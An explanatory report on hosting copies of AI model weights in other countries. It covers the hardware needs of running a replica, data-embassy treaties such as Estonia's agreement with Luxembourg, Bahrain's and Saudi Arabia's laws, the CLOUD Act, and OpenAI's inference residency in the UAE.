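# Hosting AI Model Weights Abroad: Continuity Against Theft and Misuse

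## What hosting a model abroad involves

Hosting AI model weights abroad means storing a copy of a trained model on computers in another country, so that its owner or users can keep running it if they lose the copy at home. The owner may be a government that relies on the model for public services, or the company that built it. Governments already do something similar with records. In 2017, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep essential registries there in a legally protected facility, an arrangement known as a data embassy. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes newer versions that provide computing power as well as storage.

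Supporters of hosting copies abroad claim that a state or company with a working copy there can keep using the model if war or disaster strikes at home or another government cuts off its access. Critics claim that each additional copy gives people another opportunity to steal, seize or misuse the model, and that nobody can recall a stolen one.

### Weights and their size

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A developer trains a model once and perhaps refines it a few times, but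 inference happens whenever anyone asks the model something.

The size of a model's file is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight. One trillion weights at 8 bits (one byte) each take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The file would be twice as large at 16 bits and half as large at 4 bits. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which should come to 1.4 terabytes. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, on the day of release, that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. The excess is probably scaling factors that the format needs, plus some parts of the model stored at higher precision. A data centre with a 10-gigabit-per-second line could send that file to another country in about 21 minutes.

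But the file is expensive to produce. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If a model that cost $200 million to train fits into 1 terabyte, each megabyte, about as much as a minute of compressed music, represents $200 of training.

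Weights are easier to guard than much else that an AI company keeps secret. RAND points out that unauthorised copying of weights is easier to notice or prevent because the files run to terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture (its structure before training) and leave with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Because weights are files, a company can confine them to a few secured servers. Hosting a replica, a further copy of the weights at another site, gives up some of that advantage.

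### A stored copy and a working service

A replica can be cold, meaning it sits in storage until someone loads it, or hot, meaning it is already in the memory of running machines and ready to serve users. Hot replicas cost much more to maintain. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and called this step "small and low-cost". It said it still has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

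Kimi K3 is a useful example of what a hot replica needs because the people who run it publish their set-ups. To run at a usable speed, the model needs its weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so in practice the whole model has to be in memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve would barely hold the file. These chips commonly come eight to a machine, so the natural minimum is two machines with 16 chips in total. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes this set-up, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip and the rest of the memory free for the text the model is processing.

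Other setups use more chips. NVIDIA's documentation, *Kimi-K3*, describes a single replica running on 32 H200 chips or 16 of the newer GB200 chips. According to the cloud company Northflank (2026), Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for production use and has published no minimum. A ministry may therefore need dozens of expensive chips to reliably run a model that fits on one drive.

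The chips in turn need serving software, which splits the model across them, queues requests and returns the answers. Setting it up can be difficult. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post from the vLLM project, which makes one such program, reports that K3 support was at first available only in ready-made packages because the software it depended on was too complicated to install separately. Serving software also affects speed. The same post reports 118 tokens per second for each user, and 370 when a second model drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. On the 16-chip set-up, vLLM's version ran into a memory bug while loading the weights, and the user got K3 running with a different program. A government that had stored only the weights abroad would face this kind of work during the emergency it was preparing for. A useful backup therefore includes serving software that has been tested on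 the chips that will run it.

Only some of a model's safeguards are in its weights. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training is in the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe further safeguards around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. These are separate programs, and an operator who runs the model without them has a less protected system than the one the developer offers to the public.

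Replicas also go out of date. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that K3's successor arrived in early November, just over three months after K3. According to 问舟's article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Moonshot made the new model by training K3 further and replacing some of its attention layers, the parts that relate pieces of text to one another. To keep up, a site would have needed new serving software and another file of similar size.

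Hosting a model also involves a building and staff. The World Economic Forum counts energy, water, land, hardware and cybersecurity among the technical requirements of AI infrastructure, and policy, talent and capital among the institutional ones. A cold replica needs very little of this. A hot replica needs continuous power and cooling, and staff who can repair it at night, so in practice more people work close to the weights. The hot replica also needs cryptographic keys, because a careful owner encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and the machines can't use them until someone releases the key.

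### Five arrangements under one name

The phrase "hosting abroad" covers several different arrangements, and it is confusing partly because it doesn't specify whose country is meant. An American company's model in a Frankfurt data centre is abroad for the company but not for a German ministry. The country where the servers are located is usually called the host state, and the country whose data or systems are on them is called the guest state. In some recent schemes, the guest can be a company.

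In the loosest sense, hosting a model abroad includes access over the internet, where the customer sends requests to a model that the provider runs in another country but never has a copy. The provider can also run a copy in a cloud region (a group of data centres) in or near the customer's country, or install one on the customer's own machines, cut off from the provider's network and perhaps from the internet. An owner who only wants insurance can leave an encrypted backup in a foreign vault. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them secret.

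Four questions separate these arrangements. The answers below are the typical ones, and contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Where do the machines stand? | Whose law applies? | Who operates them? | Who holds the keys to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Wherever the provider puts them | That of the provider's home country and of the country where the machines stand | The provider | The provider |
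| Provider-run copy in a local cloud region | In the customer's country or a nearby one | Local law, and usually the provider's home law too | The provider, or a local partner | The provider |
| Copy on the customer's disconnected machines | On the customer's premises or in another secure facility | Mainly local law, though the supplier remains subject to its own | The customer's staff or a cleared local contractor | Depends on the contract |
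| Stored encrypted backup | In a vault in the host state | The host state's law, except where a treaty or statute limits it | A local data centre or the owner's staff | The owner |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Wherever the user likes | The user's law and that of the country where the machines stand, plus the licence | The user or a hired provider | Nobody, since the weights are public |

When cloud companies talk about keys, they usually mean different ones from those in the column on keys. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud services in which the customer keeps its encryption keys outside the provider's cloud and can withdraw them at any time. Those keys protect the customer's data. A ministry that withdraws them makes its files unreadable to the provider, which may be what it wants, but doing so doesn't give it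 a model it can run alone.

Hosting a model on local servers also does not necessarily remove it from foreign jurisdiction or give the host country ownership of it. Some American cloud companies have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies to servers on European soil. They also describe clouds in which a local company operates the provider's technology, an attempt to change which country's law applies by changing who runs the service. OpenAI's programme for foreign governments can bring the company's models into data centres in a partner country, but by their account the partner buys only access to the models.

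A customer who depends on the internet or on a provider-run cloud region can lose the service whenever the provider stops it, by choice or under orders. Disconnected machines give the customer more independence, provided it can start the model without requesting a key from the supplier. An encrypted backup helps only if the customer has the keys and enough chips to run the model. It can't be used if the only keys are lost along with the customer's data centres.

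### Why a model is not like a backup of records

States have long kept spare copies of land registers and tax records, but a leaked model does a different kind of harm. A leaked population register harms the people whose details are in it, whereas anyone who obtains the weights of a capable closed model can use them repeatedly against targets that have nothing to do with the host, the guest or the developer. According to RAND, abusing stolen weights requires only two other things, computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Bengio and colleagues point out that the new holder could also remove the model's safeguards, and would face none of the commercial or legal pressure that makes a developer careful.

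A hot replica of a model is the most useful copy in an emergency, but it is more exposed than a copy kept encrypted in storage. A backup of records can stay encrypted for years until someone needs it, whereas a hot replica has to use its weights all day. On ordinary hardware, the weights are therefore unencrypted in the machines' memory, though some newer chips offer protection there too.

Stolen weights lose value as open-weight models catch up. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A thief who takes a closed model has an advantage roughly until an equally good model is free to download. That can still be long enough to do serious damage if the model is good at something like breaking into computer networks.

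Theft is largely not a concern for open-weight models. RAND excludes them from its analysis because securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. On the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Willison counted seven providers offering the model through a single marketplace. A government that hosts K3 in a neighbouring country therefore exposes nothing that a thief couldn't already download. The government still has to find chips and staff, and make sure that nobody has tampered with its copy.

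If a ministry trains an open model further on confidential files, the new weights are secret and can leak like any others. Open models can also carry licence conditions. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A government that pays a large cloud company to run K3 therefore still depends indirectly on a contract with a firm in China.

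## Legal protection for servers on foreign soil

A country's police and courts can normally search or seize a server on its soil, or order the operator to hand over the data on it. A foreign government that wants to rule this out needs a promise from the host state, and most such promises draw on the law of embassies. The main source of that law is the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (reprinted in full by the Centre for International Law in Singapore). Almost every state has joined it, according to Denza's introductory note for the United Nations, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009).

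### What the Vienna Convention protects

Article 22 makes the premises of a diplomatic mission inviolable. The host state's agents may not enter without the consent of the head of mission, and they may not search the property inside, requisition it or seize it for a creditor. The host state must also protect the building against intruders. Denza explains that its agents need consent even in an emergency or when the diplomats inside are abusing their protection.

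Article 24 protects the mission's archives and documents "wherever they may be", so a file in a car or a rented warehouse is still protected. The host may not inspect it or let anyone use it in court. Denza's *Inviolability of the Archives* adds that the drafters chose "inviolable" to convey that the host must both keep its own officials away from the archives and guard them against everyone else.

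Under Article 27, a mission may send messages in code, and nobody may open or detain its diplomatic bag. If two states break off relations, Article 45 requires the host to keep protecting the mission's premises, property and archives, "even in case of armed conflict". The departing state may leave them in the care of a third country that the host accepts.

A government could use these rules today for a cold replica of a model. The weights fit on a drive that can travel in the diplomatic bag, and the host's police aren't allowed to open the embassy safe. A hot replica is harder to host. Few embassies have the power and cooling for sixteen or more accelerators, and a data centre in another town is probably not part of the embassy. Article 12 requires the host's consent before a mission opens offices in another locality. Article 3 lists a mission's functions, such as representing its country,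 negotiating and reporting home. The list is open-ended, but running public services for people back home is very different from anything on it, and Article 41 forbids using the premises in a way incompatible with the mission's functions.

The word "archives" is also a problem, because Article 24 covers only the archives of the mission, which are a small part of what a state keeps. In *Bancoult (No 3)* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that lawyers for a Chagos islander could rely on a cable from the American embassy in London that WikiLeaks had published. Nobody had shown that the cable came from the embassy's own archive rather than from a copy elsewhere in the American government, and it was already public. A national database or a model that a ministry runs from its own capital, on servers that no ambassador controls, would have trouble qualifying as part of a mission's archives.

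Three partners at the law firm Baker Botts conclude in Bloomberg Law that a state would take a risk by relying on the diplomatic treaties alone. They recommend a binding treaty that has effect in the host's domestic law before any data moves.

### Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg

Estonia and Luxembourg had come to the same view in 2017. They wrote their own treaty of ten articles, whose preamble describes the Vienna Convention as "not sufficient" for hosting data and information systems. Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés printed the treaty with the bill to approve it, *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017).

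In a memorandum attached to the bill, the government explained that the data centre is not an embassy in law or in diplomacy, and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Estonia rents a room in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg has promised not to do certain things there. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, a page for the general public, wrongly describes the data centres as "sovereign territory" of the country that owns the data. Even an ordinary embassy stands on the host country's territory.

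Under Article 3, Luxembourg may not search, requisition or seize the premises, and no official may enter without approval from Estonia's authorised representative. But the treaty presumes approval if there is a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety, so the room has less legal protection than an embassy. While the room stores data such as land registers, such an emergency would probably be something like a burst pipe, but if it held a capable AI model, a host government might argue that a cyberattack launched from the room also counts. The treaty's wording doesn't clearly exclude that reading.

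Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises as well as it protects itself. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill took this to mean NATO's standards of physical security, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023). The committee also thought the risk of an online attack was fairly small because the centre would have no link to the internet. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a hot replica of a model, which needs an outside network connection to answer requests from ministries in Tallinn.

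Article 5 gives immunity "from every form of legal process" to the equipment and software licences that Estonia installs. Article 1 defines the equipment as equipment that Estonia owns and uses for storage, and that the two governments' technical authorities have agreed on. Accelerators rented from a cloud company might therefore not be covered. Even if Estonia owned the chips, it would be wise to get Luxembourg to confirm that machines for running a model count as storage equipment.

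Article 6 solves the problem with archives by counting all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room as archives of the Republic of Estonia, so nobody has to show that an embassy controls them. Estonia may use any encryption for its official communications. If communications fail, Luxembourg must give the room the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

In return, Article 7 forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with the purpose of the agreement or with other rules of international law. Under Article 8, disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side has two months to name one, and if appointments are still missing after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to make them. If Luxembourg broke the treaty, a binding ruling against it would probably take many months, and someone could copy a model in less than an hour.

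Either state can end the agreement under Article 10 by giving 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it can't identify one, it must protect the data and equipment like its own archives until a legal representative appears. This clause would matter most if another country had occupied Estonia, although Luxembourg would still have to decide which claimant was the legal representative. Two years' notice is generous for a model, since a replica current on the day of the notice would be badly out of date by the end.

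The agreement gives no immunity to people. Under the Vienna Convention, a court can't make diplomats give evidence, nor technical staff whom the guest state sends to its embassy. An Estonian engineer who works in the data centre without an embassy post has no such protection. A Luxembourg judge can therefore call an engineer who knows the passwords as a witness, even though the judge may not touch the servers.

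### Monaco, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it on 9 November 2022 (DLA Piper, *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg*, 2022). Approval took sixteen months, compared with five for Estonia's agreement. Both would be too slow for a government that began negotiating only after a crisis had started.

The French text, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7957* (2022), is more careful in several places. It makes Monaco's data and systems themselves inviolable, without calling what Monaco stores "archives". It bars Luxembourg officials from accessing the data remotely as well as from entering the room, and it forbids intercepting the communications that Monaco uses to manage its systems. Equipment on its way to the room is treated like a diplomatic bag. The emergency clause is narrower than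 Estonia's because it presumes consent only when someone has to enter to protect the premises themselves, so a host could hardly use it to justify breaking in to stop a model.

Monaco got less than Estonia in other respects. Its equipment is immune from execution, meaning seizure to satisfy a judgment, whereas Estonia's is immune from every form of legal process. Either side can end the agreement with 12 months' notice. The preamble also limits the agreement's purpose to data and systems that Monaco holds in exercising its sovereign powers, which matters if somebody wants to sell access to a model.

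Bahrain's approach doesn't require a treaty. Under the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), the government designates foreign countries and local data centres. When a government or private company from a designated country stores content in a designated centre, that country's courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. The decree defines content to include software, data, and any computational results that the customer obtains from the cloud service, so it seems to cover both a model that a company uploads and a new version that it trains there.

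Bahrain's decree has no provision making premises inviolable, and it doesn't protect the machines. If a court in the customer's home country issues a final order to disclose the content and asks for help, Bahrain's judges and attorney general must enforce it. Bahrain can also remove a country or a data centre from its list, though the law continues to apply for 120 days afterwards. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, an article on the World Economic Forum's proposed framework, names Switzerland among the countries whose law can apply in Bahrain under the decree.

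Saudi Arabia has proposed a mixture of both models. Its technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. CST (2025) described one type of data centre for foreign governments and two for large AI and cloud companies. The law was still a draft in May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. It would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

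A private hub would serve one foreign government under a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The draft law offers immunities for "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, so Saudi Arabia, unlike Luxembourg, would protect people. In an extended hub, a company would host services for itself or its own subscribers under a guest country's law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The extended hub comes closest to what an AI developer would want, but lawyers disagree about how much protection it offers. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reports that the rules for private hubs would apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the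 future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on immunities unclear.

The virtual hub resembles the Bahraini arrangement. A Saudi provider would host customers' content under the law of the customer's country, with no immunities. Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that the hosting or processing might be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). A host government would rarely have grounds to claim this about stored records, but could find them fairly easily for a general-purpose model that thousands of people might be using for many purposes.

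The Saudi cabinet could also terminate any hub to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. By contrast, Article 45 of the Vienna Convention protects an embassy's archives even after relations break down. A guest government could try to negotiate a long transition period in its bilateral agreement.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it protects | Entry in an emergency | How protection ends |
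|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (1961) | States with a diplomatic mission | Mission premises, archives, communications and staff | Only with consent | Premises and archives stay protected after relations break off |
| Estonia–Luxembourg (2017) | Estonia | The room, Estonia's equipment, everything Estonia stores there | Consent presumed for fire and other dangers to safety | 24 months' notice |
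| Bahrain's decree (2018) | Companies and governments from designated countries | Foreign jurisdiction over content, but no inviolability | No special rule | 120 days after removal from the list |
| Monaco–Luxembourg (2021) | Monaco | The room, equipment and data, including against remote access | Consent presumed if needed to protect the room | 12 months' notice |
| Saudi draft, private and extended hubs (2025) | Guest governments, and companies that they sponsor | Whatever the bilateral agreement grants | Local authorities may intervene | Period set in the bilateral agreement |
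| Saudi draft, virtual hubs (2025) | Customers of approved Saudi providers | Foreign jurisdiction over content | Saudi authorities may act against harmful uses | 120 days or longer |

### Do model weights count as archives?

Courts don't seem to have ruled on whether model weights count as protected archives, so the answer has to come from the wording of the treaties. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't define archives, but the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations does, and its definition includes tapes, registers, ciphers and codes. Secret weights fit the rule's purpose of protecting a state's confidential information well enough, although a file of weights is not much like a register, since nobody can look anything up in it directly. Whether the weights are protected also depends heavily on whose model it is and who uses it.

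The easiest case is a model the state owns, such as an open-weight model that Estonia has trained further on its own files. In Luxembourg, the weights would count as archives under Article 6, which covers all data Estonia stores in the room, and the serving software would count as an information system. Luxembourg could hardly object to Estonia using the model to answer questions for its ministries. It would have a better case if Estonia used the model to break into other countries' computers, because Article 7 also rules out uses that conflict with international law.

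Suppose instead that a government obtains a copy of a company's closed model under licence and stores it in its protected room. Under Estonia's agreement the weights would still be archives, because that status depends on who stores the data, not who owns it. Monaco's agreement is ambiguous. Article 7 covers data that Monaco stores, but Article 2 refers to data belonging to Monaco, and licensed weights belong to the developer. These clauses also matter to the developer. If Estonia kept using a model after its licence ran out, the developer couldn't get a Luxembourg court to seize the servers and would have only the remedies the contract gave it elsewhere.

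A company that hosts its own model in its own name has no protected archive, because diplomatic law protects states. It can use Bahrain's decree, which shifts jurisdiction over the content but doesn't keep the police out. Or it can wait for the Saudi extended hub and persuade its home government to sign an agreement.

The company might also ask a friendly government to become the formal custodian of the weights while the company runs everything. *Equatorial Guinea v. France*, which the ICJ decided in 2020, suggests that this would be risky. French investigators looking into the finances of Equatorial Guinea's vice-president had begun seizing luxury cars at a mansion in Paris. Within days, Equatorial Guinea announced that the mansion was part of its embassy. The court held that a building doesn't become embassy premises if the host objects promptly and its objection is neither arbitrary nor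 discriminatory. France had objected within a week or so, and Equatorial Guinea lost. The ruling wouldn't bind arbitrators interpreting a data-hosting treaty, which has its own definitions. Still, a state that relabels a commercial server room as its own after an investigation has started should expect to lose too. Getting the host's written agreement at the outset would be much safer.

The hardest case is a model in the protected room that serves paying customers. Hot replicas are expensive, and a government might want to sell spare capacity to local banks or hospitals in peacetime. Most countries no longer give states full immunity for their commercial dealings, so a customer with a complaint about the service could probably sue the state. Separate rules govern seizure of the servers. A 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity, which few states have ratified but courts sometimes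 cite, shields a state's archives from seizure only if they are "not placed or intended to be placed on sale". A state that sells answers from a model isn't selling the weights, so the weights might keep this protection, though a creditor's lawyer would certainly argue otherwise.

The treaty with Estonia has no commercial exception. Its immunities would probably still apply if the servers had a few paying customers, but Luxembourg could object under Article 7 that the room is for hosting Estonian data and systems, not for selling AI services to banks. It would have an even stronger argument against Monaco, because the preamble to Monaco's agreement refers to sovereign powers. A small fee for a public service, like the charge for a copy of a birth certificate, is unlikely to cause trouble in either case.

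Luxembourg would not be entitled to enter the premises even if it were right that a use was incompatible. Neither agreement ends immunity because of misuse, and embassy practice is similar. Denza recalls that after someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman, Britain broke off relations and let everyone in the building leave under immunity. A host that suspects misuse of a data embassy can go to arbitration or give notice to end the agreement. Having to wait 12 or 24 months is a drawback for a host worried about a dangerous model, and it might refuse to give AI systems the same terms as land registers.

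Most of these doubts are easy to resolve in advance. A guest state could ask for an article providing that weights are archives no matter who owns them, that rented accelerators are protected equipment, and that named classes of customer may use the model. The host would probably want something in return, perhaps a faster procedure for stopping harmful use.

### The limits of immunity

Luxembourg's promise binds only Luxembourg, so it does not stop a third country's government from pressuring a company that has access to the servers. The best-known legal instrument for this is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of Microsoft's refusal to comply with an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Congress settled the dispute by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to produce customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever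 they are stored.

The Act's reach therefore depends on whether an American provider can access the data. An American judge has no provider to order if Estonia owns the machines, runs them with its own staff and holds the keys. If an American cloud company administers the system remotely, a judge can order it to produce the data, and an agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg is no defence. The company can ask the court to set the order aside only on limited grounds. If the customer alone has the encryption keys, the company can hand over only encrypted files, since the Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt. This protects a cold replica more than a hot one, which has to be decrypted to run.

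The CLOUD Act concerns the disclosure of customers' data. That would include a ministry's prompts and documents, and probably a model that the ministry had trained and stored with the provider. The Act does not give anyone the power to switch off a service. The American government would use other laws for that, such as sanctions and export controls. If it wanted a copy of an American developer's own weights, it could serve an order on the developer in the United States.

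Treaties do not bind thieves either. The host has a duty to protect the premises, but if it fails, the guest can complain only after the harm is done. The clearest example is the American embassy in Tehran, which militants stormed in November 1979. Iran's new government later approved the seizure. In 1980 the ICJ found that Iran had violated the Vienna Convention and ordered it to release the hostages and return the premises and archives. Denza credits the judgment with helping the United States keep international support until Algeria brokered the hostages' release. But the judgment did not keep the archives secret. The militants pieced together shredded documents and published them in dozens of volumes. A court can likewise order the return of stolen weights, but the thief can keep a copy without anyone being able to tell.

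Inviolability also does not protect servers from bombs. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States said was a mistake. An enemy might deliberately bomb a data centre full of accelerators that another country's government relies on in wartime, because it is a more obvious target than an embassy.

Finally, the arrangement depends on the host continuing to consent. On 5 April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president to whom Mexico had just granted asylum. There was little doubt that the raid was illegal, but Ecuador's government went ahead anyway. Mexico broke off relations and sued at the ICJ, but Glas went to prison.

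Such raids are rare. Denza attributes this to every state being both a host and a guest, so that a state that mistreated foreign diplomats would bring harm to its own diplomats abroad. Data embassies lack this balance. Luxembourg hosts servers for Estonia and Monaco, but neither hosts any for Luxembourg under these agreements. Luxembourg's main restraint is its reputation. Its government presented both agreements to parliament as part of a strategy to make the country a centre of digital trust, and a single raid would ruin that business. This gives Luxembourg good reason to leave alone registers that are of no use to it, but it is less clear that reputation would restrain a host that badly wanted the model stored on its soil.

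## Current arrangements for running AI in another country

At the end of 2026, most AI systems that companies run abroad depend on commercial contracts, not on treaties like Estonia's. Typically an American company supplies the model or cloud software, and a local partner may supply the building or staff. Customers often want faster responses or want to keep their data in the country, and continuity in an emergency may be a secondary aim.

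The earlier questions about location, law, operators and keys apply to these projects too. In practice, it also matters whether a closed model's weights physically leave the developer's country and who can switch the system off.

### OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI started its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 partnerships under it. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres, though OpenAI has shelved its Stargate project in Britain. Six were purely educational, so a partnership doesn't necessarily bring a copy of a model into the country.

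The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was Stargate's first foreign partner. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), OpenAI, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced in May 2025 that they would build a cluster called Stargate UAE on a new 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The cluster would draw 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave that date in late October.

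The Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. OpenAI and Oracle therefore control what runs on it.

OpenAI already runs models in the UAE. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI began offering "inference residency" there to eligible companies and public bodies. OpenAI promises these customers that the accelerators processing their prompts and files will be in the region they choose. The only other regions on offer are the United States and Europe, and OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) dates the European option to January 2026. The terms, set out in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, do not name the data centres, so it is unclear whether the chips used in the UAE belong to Stargate UAE.

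The terms also don't mention weights, but the chips can't run the models without them, so OpenAI's closed weights are almost certainly in the UAE, at least while the service is running. The terms don't identify who holds the keys. In a separate security statement about its country partnerships, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models "without our direct approval", and mentions hardware-backed security and strong cryptography. This suggests that OpenAI keeps the keys itself, but the statement is a general policy and doesn't describe any particular site.

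The copy in the UAE has been older than the best model OpenAI offers elsewhere. At launch, customers there could use only GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.6 models were already out. OpenAI later added GPT-5.5 and one of the GPT-5.6 models. The whole GPT-5.6 family was available there by November, but OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in early September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

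Some of this delay may be deliberate. OpenAI says in its security statement that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments, and that it evaluates the risks before each deployment. A shortage of chips or ordinary engineering work could also explain the delay. An older model is less attractive to a thief, and the delay probably matters little to a ministry if that model can already do the job.

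OpenAI also warns that the service may still log users in, route their requests and extract text from uploaded documents outside the UAE. If someone cut the country's internet cables, the service might stop because no one could log in, even if the chips in Abu Dhabi still worked. A customer buying the service for continuity should ask OpenAI to show that it works with the foreign connections disconnected.

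The Abu Dhabi government is one of the first public users. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement of 2 November under which OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules. The project first turns policies and regulations into a form AI systems can read. Officials can then trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. A pilot on food imports, with the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority, is already running on chips in UAE data centres.

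If the AI service failed tomorrow, officials could presumably go back to checking food imports by hand. That will get harder as use spreads, because fewer clerks will have checked permits without AI. OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE, and Abu Dhabi says it wants the world's first "AI-native" government.

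*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also been working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE's government, fine-tuned to suit the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so this would create a new closed model for one foreign customer. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models are proprietary and that partner countries can't retrain them independently. If the two sides fell out, the UAE would probably lose its customised model along with the standard one.

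OpenAI doesn't specify in its public terms who can switch the system off, but several parties could. OpenAI decides who may use its models, the operators can shut down the machines, and the Emirati authorities can order the operators to do so or cut off the power. The Abu Dhabi government couldn't keep the service running without OpenAI's cooperation.

### Chip licences and Microsoft's deal with G42

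The American government also has influence over these projects, because Nvidia needs its permission to sell advanced chips to the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes how slowly this permission came. In May 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to many countries, but older licensing rules stayed in place. In November, the department finally authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, which is half the size of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

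Permission can also depend on politics that have nothing to do with AI. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from July that the Trump administration was giving the UAE more chips as a reward for its help in the war with Iran. A later administration could withhold chips. The chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but the site would struggle to replace them or to run larger models.

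*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a voluntary US programme that lets data-centre operators buy advanced chips if they have advance government approval and accept strict security and compliance measures. For chips in the UAE, the website UAE Perspectives lists regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by the US and Emirati governments. OpenAI relies partly on Oracle to handle chip export controls. Its infrastructure chief, Peter Hoeschele, called Oracle "our one-stop-shop for any country" in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025).

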